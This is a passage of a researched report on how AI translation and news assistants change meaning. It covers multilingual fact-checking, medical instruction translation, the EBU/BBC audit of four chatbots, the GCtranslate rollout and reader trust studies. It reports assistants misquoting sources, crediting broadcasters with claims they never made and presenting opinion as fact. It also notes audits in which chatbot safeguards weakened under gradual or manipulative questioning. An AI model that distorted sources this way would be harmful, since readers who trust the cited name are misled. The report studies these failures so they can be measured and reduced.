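| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |

Translating the Romanian claims into English raised Llama's correct answers from 34 to 96. The translations must have kept enough of the claims' meaning for Llama to judge them, so its main difficulty was with Romanian itself. A Romanian speaker who relied on this model would have got much worse answers than an English speaker, even though no translation had damaged the claims.

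Shah attributes part of the remaining gap, between 50.53% and 80%, to context lost in translation. This may contribute, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The English and Romanian sets have different mixes of verdicts, so they don't contain the same 190 claims, and the Romanian claims may be harder. Shah also reports that GPT-4o-mini translated the claims but doesn't say whether it translated the evidence. The remaining gap also depends on the model, since for Romanian it is 29 points with Llama and 16 with Qwen, although both received the same translations.

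Another weakness of the accuracy figures is that almost all the claims were false (181 of 190 in English and 171 of 190 in Romanian), and none had the label "supported". A model that called everything "refuted" would have scored 90% on Romanian. Llama may have scored low partly because it chose "not enough evidence" more often in Romanian.

The scoring is also unclear. The paper states that its scores cover only claims labelled "refuted", but Llama's 70.53% for German equals 134 of 190, and only 109 German claims had that label. An experimenter could measure lost meaning by having people and software each translate the English claims and evidence into Romanian and back, then comparing the verdicts on the original and the two back-translated versions.

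Shah's other experiment altered details in the most relevant sentences of the evidence. Llama's English accuracy fell from 80% to 22% when 40% of those sentences were altered, and to 17% when 70% were. Replacing the same shares of sentences with random ones reduced accuracy much less. A mistranslated name or number in a key sentence could mislead a fact-checking system in the same way, and the sentence would still look relevant.

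### Instructions for patients

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 400 translations of discharge instructions into seven languages. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of them. The rate was 94% for Spanish and 90% for Tagalog, but only 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an "anti-tank missile".

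A patient usually receives several instructions at once. If each of ten instructions had an independent 94% chance of being translated correctly, as in Spanish, all ten would be correct 54% of the time. At the Armenian rate, all ten would be correct about once in 400 times.

Tests of language models found the same divide a few years later. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster et al., 2024) compared both systems with professional translators. The machine translations were about as good as the professional ones in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese but clearly worse in Haitian Creole, where they also contained more errors that could affect a child's care.

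Models have improved since then. Armenian, the weakest of the seven languages in 2021, was close to Ukrainian in the 2026 WMT scores. But WMT used news, social media posts, software text and videos, and a model with a high average score can still occasionally name the wrong drug. To check for such errors, a hospital would have to repeat Taira and colleagues' test with its own instructions, in every language it uses, and count dangerous errors separately.

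### Small Wikipedias

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so developers routinely train on it. An editor who doesn't speak the language can produce hundreds of articles with a translation tool and publish them unchecked. Developers then collect these articles as examples of the language and train new translation tools on the earlier tools' errors.

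A few enthusiastic editors can quickly raise the share of faulty text in a small Wikipedia by adding machine translations. Suppose fluent speakers have written 1,000 articles, in which 1% of sentences contain a language error, and somebody adds 1,500 machine translations of the same length, in which 30% of sentences do. The share of faulty sentences rises from 1% to about 18%. A model trained on the collection gets no label showing which articles are machine translations.

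*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025, *MIT Technology Review*) reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. In the Greenlandic edition, an article gave Canada a population of 41. Kenneth Wehr, who ran that edition, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it. He deleted many of the articles and eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

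Other communities have kept control of their Wikipedia editions by growing them slowly. Fluent speakers of Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, check the articles in their edition and use it to keep the language alive. Wikipedia's translation tool measures how much of the machine-translated draft an editor has changed. It can block an article with too few changes, and communities can ask for a stricter limit. This check catches people who publish the draft untouched, but it doesn't test whether the editor knows the language.

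It is still uncertain how much training on machine-translated articles damages translation systems. The articles clearly enter training data, but developers also filter their collections and add other text. Isolating the articles' effect would require training two otherwise identical systems, one of them without the articles in its training data.

### What helps

The cheapest remedy is to check the language of the output. Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each candidate translation that appeared to be in the wrong language:

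adjusted score = z − 3p

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the metric's score exceeds the average for that document, and p is the identifier's confidence that the language is wrong. Suppose a Russian candidate has z = 1.2 and a Kazakh one has z = 1.1. If the identifier labels the first as Russian with 90% confidence, its adjusted score falls to −1.5 and the Kazakh translation is chosen. The penalty removed every flagged translation and barely lowered the metric's average score. But it also lowered the scores of correct Indonesian translations that the identifier mistook for Malay, and identifiers are probably least reliable for the rarest languages.

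Small amounts of text from competent translators can improve translation systems considerably. For *Small Data, Big Impact*, Maillard and colleagues (2023) paid professionals to translate about 6,000 sentences into each of 39 low-resource languages. Adding these sentences clearly improved the systems, even those already trained on larger collections of lower-quality text or on millions of machine-made sentence pairs. Only native speakers can confirm that a test measures what it should.

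Dictionary entries in the prompt can supply words that a model has rarely seen. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists systems that use dictionaries for Belarusian and for Ainu, an Indigenous language of Japan. The organizers of WMT's terminology task state their main finding in their paper's title, "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". This difficulty seriously limits the method for languages whose dictionaries lack modern medical or legal words. A glossary also can't supply a hedge that the language expresses through a verb ending.

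The evidence on dedicated translation models is mixed. *Hy-MT3* describes a Tencent model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. On 64 lower-resource languages paired with English, it scored 92.7 out of 100, up from 67.8 for its predecessor and close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 93.8. Two LLM judges, one from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family, gave these scores. The DeepSeek judge scored highest on the same test when it reasoned before translating, and a newer Qwen model came second, which suggests that the judges may favour their own output and that of related models. A different judge ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first. Tencent compared the DeepSeek and Qwen judges with human annotators only on Chinese and English. The same scoring method also agreed well with human scores for eight of WMT's 2026 translation directions when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the judge. Neither test shows how well the DeepSeek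 and Qwen judges work for the 64 languages.

Human scores for older dedicated translation models are a reason to be cautious about automatic metrics. In Kanojia and colleagues' experiment, Google's TranslateGemma scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the metric MetricX, and Tencent's earlier HY-MT1.5 scored only slightly lower than them. But human raters gave the selected translations from the two dedicated models average scores of 54 and 53, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5 and 81 for Gemini. Although the documents differed from model to model, the six strong systems scored about the same on both groups of documents, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. For Belarusian, passages from the open translation models averaged only 41.5.

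## Audits of products in use

In most laboratory experiments, researchers give a model a known text and compare its output with that text. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the news usually supplies only a question. The product may search the web, choose some pages and pass text from them to a language model, which writes an answer with links. In an audit, researchers ask the finished product questions, so they test all these steps together.

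### Four assistants and 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of this kind, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, chosen from ones audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

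Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. Editorializing means adding a value judgment that the cited source doesn't contain. For each criterion, the journalists could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. The companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

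| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the overall figures considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. Gemini was no worse than the others on accuracy. Across all answers, 20% had significant accuracy issues, and the rates for the four assistants ranged from 18% to 22%. Gemini's main problem was sourcing. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made a wrong or unverifiable attribution, such as "according to RTVE". No other assistant made such attributions in more than 4% of its answers.

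The test may have encouraged these false credits. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded to the request for a broadcaster's sources by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Most people don't add such a request, so they may see fewer false credits of this type.

Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of the assistants' answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or that required them to attribute disputed claims. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including the extra ones that some broadcasters added to the shared set.

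The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers per language, giving a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain the whole range. But the EBU warns against treating these results as a ranking of languages, because journalists may have applied the scale differently and some broadcasters' websites may be easier for the assistants to search.

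The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they compete with these products for audiences and want regulators to act on the findings. But their journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misstates their reporting, and the published examples are specific enough for readers to judge individually.

### Two rounds at the BBC

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Comparing only the BBC's results from both rounds gives some idea of how the assistants changed.

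| Significant issue | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) | Fall in percentage points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% | 14 (6 to 22) |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6 (−1 to 13) |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 9 (3 to 15) |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | 9 (5 to 13) |

The intervals treat every answer as independent, but the four assistants answered the same questions, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider. The overall improvement is still too large to be due to chance, though the improvement in accuracy could be. The fall in opinions presented as fact is the result most relevant to meaning drift, and it is clear even in samples of this size.

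The conditions also changed between rounds. The EBU and BBC wrote a new set of shared questions, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. If the free versions were weaker, the comparison understates the improvement. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy didn't improve. Gemini, which ran on 2.5 Flash in the second round, had significant accuracy issues in 25% of answers, down from 46%.

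The companies that made these models have since replaced them, so the percentages apply only to the products of mid-2025. The types of error are likely to last longer than the rates, because any assistant that answers from news articles has to attribute the words it repeats to the right source.

### Misquotation and false credit

The toolkit sorts the failures into 38 types. Quotations are the simplest to check, since the words inside the quotation marks should match the source exactly. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted the least.

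Some altered quotations keep most of the meaning. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the head of their union said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity's answer quoted her as saying that they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions", which keeps her grievance but attributes milder words to her. The same answer contained two other quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

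In another case, the European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity replaced those words with "remain unmet", which turned a statement about the EU's rules into a finding about Turkey. It kept the quotation marks but left out who was speaking.

A misquotation can also build up over several steps. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only "stupid" in quotation marks. ChatGPT then quoted him as saying "stupid trade war". The Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada thought the mistake probably began with the news reports. If so, the journalists' paraphrase was reasonable but easy to turn into a misquotation.

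Assistants often presented an opinion as fact by leaving out who had expressed it. When asked what NATO does, Copilot wrote that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of the politician Alexandr Vondra, taken from a Czech Radio interview. Copilot also presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. The journalists found significant problems of this sort in 6% of answers.

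Other answers kept an attribution but named the wrong party. A news story often contains one attribution inside another, as in "the broadcaster reports that a researcher says the risk has risen". If an answer drops the inner one, the broadcaster seems to be making the claim. For example, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of fire in Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán's reforms, although SVT had only reported the criticism.

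A summary can also mislead by misstating the scope of a finding. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The correct share is 86% of the events studied, but a reader of ChatGPT's answer would calculate 11%.

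The toolkit has no separate type for a lost hedge, but it includes the right level of certainty under "context" and an over-confident tone among operational problems. Counting hedges wouldn't fill this gap. In an answer about the Myanmar earthquake, Gemini wrote that the US Geological Survey had estimated that the death toll "could exceed 10,000", which has a hedge but omits the probability. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE said that the correct version was a 35% chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

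### When the source is the problem

An answer that matches its source can still be wrong, because the assistant may have chosen an article that is old, satirical or about something else. This is a retrieval failure, which happens before the model rewords anything. The examples below come from the EBU's two documents.

| Answer | Cited source | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot: a vaccine trial for bird flu is under way in Oxford | A BBC article from 2006 | Retrieval: the source was almost 20 years old |
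| Copilot: NATO has 30 members | A news story from 2023, which Copilot reported accurately | Retrieval: Sweden had joined since |
| ChatGPT, in May 2025: Francis is the pope | A page with the correct information about his successor | The model didn't use what the source said |
| ChatGPT: seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe | A figure for the UK alone | Drift: the answer widened the scope |

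The answer about the pope is difficult to classify because the model may have relied on what it learned in training, before Francis died, in which case the cited page had little influence on the answer. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope, even though its answer gave the date of his death.

The published categories don't show what share of the 45% is drift. The accuracy rating covers agreement with the facts as well as with the source, so a faithful report of an outdated article counts as inaccurate. The sourcing rating also counts missing links, which make an answer hard to verify but don't change its meaning. The ratings for quotations, opinion and editorializing come closer to measuring drift. About 5% of all answers had a significant quotation problem, 6% presented opinion as fact, and 6% of answers that used a broadcaster's content added editorializing. An answer can have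 more than one of these problems, so the figures can't be added together.

The EBU presents one pair of answers as an example of different users getting different facts, but the difference may also come from the sources. In ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada, the main targets of Trump's trade war were Canada and Mexico. In Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, the main target was the European Union. The two broadcasters had used different assistants, and each had asked for its own coverage, which naturally concentrates on what the tariffs mean at home. Each answer may have matched its sources and still given the reader a lopsided picture.

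Sometimes an assistant can't access the best sources. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports a McGill University political scientist's explanation that Quebec's news outlets don't let chatbots access their content, so voters couldn't get the most accurate and current information from chatbots. Even a model that faithfully relayed every article it could access would have this problem.

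### The Canadian government's translator

A translation tool works on text the user supplies, so an audit of one doesn't have to account for retrieval. GCtranslate, the Canadian government's AI translator, works between English and French and was trained on the work of the government's own translators. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs it, gave its staff an early version in June 2025. Zepporah Toh, who directs the department's AI services, says the tool had translated 142 million words after the first months of the pilot, in a talk published as the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026). The total had passed 300 million by June 2026, according to iPhone in Canada's *Federal Government Expands GCtranslate AI Across All Departments* (2026).

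That month the government extended the tool to all departments after a pilot that the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) describes as successful. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many translation errors in the tool's first six months. The wider launch had happened less than five months earlier, so these errors must date mostly from the pilot.

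Both descriptions could be right. Toh's evidence of success is how much people use the tool, and the talk gives no error rate. A large number of errors doesn't establish a rate either. If GCtranslate made one serious error in every 10,000 words, 142 million words would contain about 14,200 of them, and most short documents would still have none. Whether that is acceptable depends on which documents contain the errors. In an invented example, a park notice says, "Visitors may not light fires." Translating this as *Les visiteurs peuvent ne pas allumer de feu* would remove the ban, because the French means that visitors are free not to light a fire.

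Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) tells government employees to review translations carefully and strongly recommends consulting professional translators when an error could affect safety or public services. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* gives laws, regulations and orders as examples of texts in which mistakes could have serious consequences. These warnings should keep some of the riskiest texts away from unchecked machine translation, but they don't measure how often the tool changes the meaning of the rest.

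The right comparison for a translation tool depends on what people would otherwise have used. According to Toh, employees had been pasting text into public websites because they didn't want to wait days or weeks for a translator, and they now use GCtranslate for everyday texts they would never have sent to one. Even with a considerable error rate, the tool could be an improvement for those texts, but the same rate could make a public notice worse if a translator would otherwise have written it.

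Errors reported by users would be a poor basis for either comparison. People report what they notice, and an employee who needs a translation may not read the other language well enough to notice that "may not" has become "may". A better audit would draw passages at random and have professional translators mark the errors and their severity. If about 1% of passages contained a serious error, the auditors would need roughly 1,500 passages to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point.

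### Accurate facts in a misleading answer

Three 2026 audits of chatbots suggest that checking an answer's facts is not enough. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can state facts correctly but still lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories and other harmful narratives because they fail on context and judgment. All three audits found that safeguards weakened under gradual, sympathetic or manipulative questioning.

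In one failure, called "Reject, then Launder", the chatbot first refuses harmful content but then inadvertently helps to make it respectable. The reader loses a reason to be sceptical, as with the dropped attributions that Park and colleagues call claim laundering.

Checking an answer claim by claim would probably miss much of the context it leaves out. A chatbot could accurately describe what believers in a conspiracy theory think, when the theory began and how many people accept it, and every claim would pass even if the answer never mentioned that investigators have disproved the theory. The EBU's journalists could mark down such an answer for lack of context, and they found significant problems of that kind in 14% of answers overall and 23% of Copilot's. Swedish journalists thought Copilot did worst because its answers were the shortest. In one answer, Copilot cited a Czech radio debate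 about Chinese exports but gave only one of the two opposing views.

The three 2026 audits and the EBU's figures measure different risks. A person who steers a chatbot toward a conspiracy theory over a long conversation isn't a typical news reader, so the 2026 findings can't show how often ordinary answers mislead. The EBU rated separate answers to set questions, so its figures don't cover what happens when someone keeps pressing a chatbot over many turns.

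### Finding the step that failed

Product audits find errors that laboratory tests exclude by design. Researchers who give a model a current article about bird flu won't discover that Copilot would have chosen one from 2006. They also won't see made-up links, satire cited as news, or the effect of hidden instructions that a company adds to a user's question.

The causes of an audit's results are hard to identify. Peters and Chin-Yee gave every model the same medical abstracts, so they could compare what different models and prompts did to the same conclusions. In the EBU audit, each assistant could draw on different pages, and the free versions of Copilot and Perplexity didn't let users choose the underlying model. When two assistants gave different answers, the cause could have been the search, the model, hidden instructions or chance. Laboratory researchers can also insert a particular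 hedge or attribution into hundreds of texts and count how often the output keeps it, whereas auditors have to wait for one to appear.

Auditors could separate errors in choosing sources from errors in relaying them by repeating their questions and supplying the source themselves. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and 6 of those 20 are still wrong when the auditors give its underlying model the best current article for each question. The other 14 errors probably came from the choice of sources, so a model that relays text more faithfully wouldn't have prevented them. This test requires the product's model and hidden instructions, which the companies have but outside auditors rarely do.

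## Whether readers and reviewers notice

A reader who sees only the AI's version can't tell that it left out a "may" from the original. Their conclusions depend on how they interpret the remaining words, and laypeople tend to interpret scientific claims more broadly than specialists do.

### How broadly people read a finding

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a generic statement because it doesn't limit which statins or patients it covers. In *Generics in science communication*, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees rated 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each participant saw a finding in only one of three forms: as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The experimenters also gave ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions 50 times each.

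Respondents used one five-point scale to rate how widely the finding applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and another to rate how credible it was. The table shows how far each group's ratings differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.24 |
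| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The differences between people are modest. A gap of 0.32 would result if about one psychologist in three gave a rating one point lower. Experts from other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople, but there were only 39 of these experts.

The paper describes these as gaps for generic wording, but its analysis of all three wordings combined gives nearly the same numbers, so they are probably averages across the three. If so, the gap for generics alone is about 0.10 points for psychologists and 0.37 for biomedical researchers, while the gap for past-tense findings is about 0.6 for both groups. If the paper's description is right, the past-tense gaps are larger, at 0.81 for psychologists and 0.72 for biomedical researchers.

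Laypeople read the same sentence as a broader claim than specialists do, and the past tense widens the difference. Specialists take "reduced" to mean that the result concerns the patients in the trial, and laypeople do so much less. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers tell models to report results in the past tense. This would make summaries more faithful, but many lay readers might still generalize from them.

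Averaged over all groups, past-tense findings scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged findings scored 0.30 points lower. Hedged findings also scored 0.14 points lower for credibility. A model that drops a hedge therefore makes a claim seem broader and slightly more credible.

The participants also chose the wording they thought best for reporting a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of those who made a choice, 64% picked "this study suggests" and 6% picked the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 26 of 50 runs, sometimes on the grounds that hedging makes a message harder for non-experts to interpret.

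Readers saw the findings without the articles they came from, and the scale doesn't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how much the reader believes it. A reader might recognize "statins reduce" as a broad claim and still doubt it.

### Trust in AI-written summaries

Readers might be more careful if they knew an AI system had written a summary, but they often can't tell. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with training in machine learning or related subjects three abstracts of the same paper: the original by the paper's authors, a version of it edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same model wrote from the full text. Half the participants were told which was which, and the others had to guess.

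Participants correctly identified who or what had written an abstract in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% expected by chance. They recognized 3 of the 33 abstracts the model had written alone and attributed 20 of them entirely to people. One participant credited such an abstract to "a well educated researcher". Others took clumsy phrases in human-written abstracts as signs of AI.

When participants knew who had written each version, 55% preferred the edited one. Those who had to guess showed no clear preference. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself builds trust, but the evidence is uneven. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human-written abstracts was 0.38 without disclosure and 0.78 with it. For model-written abstracts, it was almost the same, 0.51 without disclosure and 0.54 with it.

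The experiment, which used a small model from 2024, showed that even trained readers get little warning of errors from an abstract's style. Participants weren't asked to check the abstracts against the papers, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have caught.

### Stated confidence

An assistant could help readers decide what to check by saying how sure it is. Terranova and colleagues tested whether such statements are reliable, using 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

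ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |aᵦ − cᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, aᵦ is the share of the group's answers that are right, and cᵦ is the group's average confidence. If a model is always 90% confident and is right 60% of the time, the error is 0.30.

The probabilities that the models assigned internally to the answer options were the best guide to accuracy, but users normally see only what the model writes. The percentages that the models wrote out were the worst guide. Confidence expressed in words was somewhat better, but its calibration error was still 0.49 in a smaller test with open questions.

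The models were also better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French was not significant. Lower accuracy did not fully explain the gap. Phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" are therefore a less reliable guide to whether an answer is correct in German or Hindi than in English, at least for models of this size.

Readers' own interpretations add to the problem. Among native speakers of the seven languages, language accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in ratings of the most doubtful phrasings, 36% for the most confident and 14% for moderate ones. Strong expressions of doubt or certainty may therefore need more care in translation than a moderate "probably", though these phrasings were not translations of one another.

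### Who opens the source

The most direct way to find a changed claim is to open the original. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

A much lower figure from the same survey, 4%, is the share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). About 9% use them for news in the 27 countries where the survey included a question about clicking, and 42% of 9% is roughly 4%.

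Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust them for news, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. But when chatbot users click through to a story, they are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify it or learn about its source. A third of people who use chatbots for news say they do so partly to translate it into their preferred language. A link to the original story is of little use to those who can't read its language.

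Browsing records show that people rarely click the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

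The researchers could not show that the Overviews caused these differences, although the differences remained after they accounted for query type and individual habits. The true rate of clicks on cited sources could be somewhat higher than 1%, because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three cited sources and collected the search pages in April, by which time some Overviews may have changed.

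*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which 34% of respondents said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview, while 26% of ChatGPT users said they would do so in a ChatGPT answer. The survey was conducted for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI products keep readers away from publishers' sites.

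The 34% and the 1% measure different things. The survey asked what people would do, while the logs cover every search that produced an Overview, including trivial ones that nobody needs to verify. The two groups also lived in different countries. Even so, the gap is large enough to make self-reports a poor substitute for logs. The 42% for chatbots needs the same caution, because no comparable logs exist for the people in that survey.

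The logs also suggest that links can expose only a small share of errors. If people open a cited source on 1% of visits, and are no more likely to do so when the answer is wrong, links would expose only about 1% of errors, even if everyone who opened the source spotted every error.

A familiar name may make readers even less likely to check. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that over 90% of the 1,000 people in the AOP survey trusted an AI answer that cited a source they completely trusted. The figure fell to about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and to about 10% for one they completely distrusted. In the EBU's audit, Gemini credited broadcasters with statements they hadn't made, which may have led the broadcasters' audiences to trust its mistakes.

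### Users who can't read the translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish were given 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance, each with a Spanish translation. Half of the translations were safe to share. Participants decided whether to share each one with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or have a bilingual person review it, once without help and again with one of four aids.

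| Aid | What the user saw | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Suspect Spanish words, coloured by severity | No significant improvement |
| Written explanation | A language model's short assessment of the translation | Improved |
| Back-translation | The Spanish translated back into English | Improved |
| Question-answer table | Questions about the guidance, answered from the original and from the back-translation | Improved most |

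Highlights are little help to people who can't read the highlighted words. When the software found no errors, it displayed "AI did not detect any errors", which could reassure users about a bad translation. Highlights and explanations also led more people than the other two aids did to switch from a correct decision to a wrong one.

The question-answer table lets an English speaker compare specific answers instead of making a vague judgment. For the fever sentence, it could show the question "Did the drug shorten fevers?" with the answers "It may have" and "Yes" side by side. Participants rated it the most helpful aid and the least mentally demanding. But it depends on the software producing the right question, and one set of answers comes from a back-translation, which can hide an error.

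The task remained hard. Only 25 of the 73 participants earned the bonus for getting more than 70% of their decisions right, and guessing would get 50% right on average. Participants were better at recognizing good translations than at catching bad ones. Five bilingual annotators had judged which of 40 translations were safe and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45). Ki and colleagues used the 20 on which the annotators agreed most, so everyday translations may be harder to judge.

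Earlier studies of back-translation had mixed results. In one, back-translation made users more confident without making their decisions more accurate. In another, set in a clinic, it helped users detect critical errors better than a quality score did.

### Professional post-editors

Professional translators can read both the source and the translation, but the quality of their final text still depends on the machine's draft. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how translators and language-technology experts edited specialised texts translated by DeepL, Systran and eTranslation. The translators generally produced worse final texts when the draft was worse, while the technology experts produced good results even from eTranslation's weak drafts.

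DeepL's output scored highest before editing, but after editing it scored slightly lower than Systran's. This may be because editors look less closely at text that already reads well. The study can't confirm this, since the difference was small and the study did not vary fluency separately from accuracy. Automatic scores barely rose after editing, but restoring a missing "may" would hardly change such a score.

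In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Some translators saw no highlights, while others saw possible errors highlighted by one of two kinds of software or by three colleagues who had edited the same texts earlier.

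All three kinds of highlight marked most of the planted errors, but none consistently made the translators faster. Of the translators who worked with highlights, two thirds were slower on medical texts with them than without, some taking twice as long, and two thirds were faster on social media posts. Highlights based on the colleagues' edits were only modestly more useful than the software's. More accurate error detection alone may therefore not help editors much, although it could still help a manager decide which texts to send them.

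Reviewers vary widely in how many errors of meaning they catch, depending on their skills and the conditions they work in. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators overlooked some of the nonsense planted in translations, and a missing "may" is much harder to notice. Popov and colleagues' linguists, who worked more slowly, found far more errors than WMT's annotators did. This suggests that time pressure causes reviewers to miss errors, although the two groups also used different methods. Controlled experiments that set deadlines and count the missed errors seem to be lacking.

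### Relying on a human check

An organization has to measure how much a human check reduces errors. If 50 of 1,000 translated notices contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 70% of them, the organization still publishes 15 faulty notices. A second reviewer who independently catches 70% of the remainder would leave four or five, but two people are likely to miss some of the same errors, especially in sentences that read well.

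The reviewer also needs to have the source and understand it. Someone who reads only the relayed version can correct its grammar and question an implausible number, but can't know that "researchers said" was left out. A user who doesn't know the target language can send doubtful translations to a bilingual reviewer. Important texts should go to that reviewer even when they look fine, because such users catch bad translations less reliably than they recognize good ones.

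Specific questions are a promising way to help reviewers notice changes in meaning. A reviewer could answer, from the source and then from the output, who makes the claim, how certain they are and whom the claim covers. Ki and colleagues' results support this kind of comparison for users who can't read the translation, but it still needs testing with professionals and with changes as small as a lost hedge.

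An organization can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in some texts and counting how many the reviewers catch. It then removes any they missed before publication. The estimate is imprecise if there are few planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 13, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 95%, compared with about 68% to 85% for 77 of 100. The planted errors should include missing hedges and wrong attributions, since a reviewer who catches every reversed number may still miss those.

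## Who answers for an error

When a reviewer misses a change in meaning, somebody else has to notice it, correct the record and make up for any harm. Up to six parties could help. The author writes the source, and the developer builds the model. The deployer is the person or organization that uses the model and decides which texts go through it. A reviewer may check the output, a publisher releases it to an audience, and a reader acts on it. One party often has several roles. For example, a company that runs its own AI assistant is developer, deployer and publisher.

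| Party | Foresee the error? | Detect it? | Prevent it? | Repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
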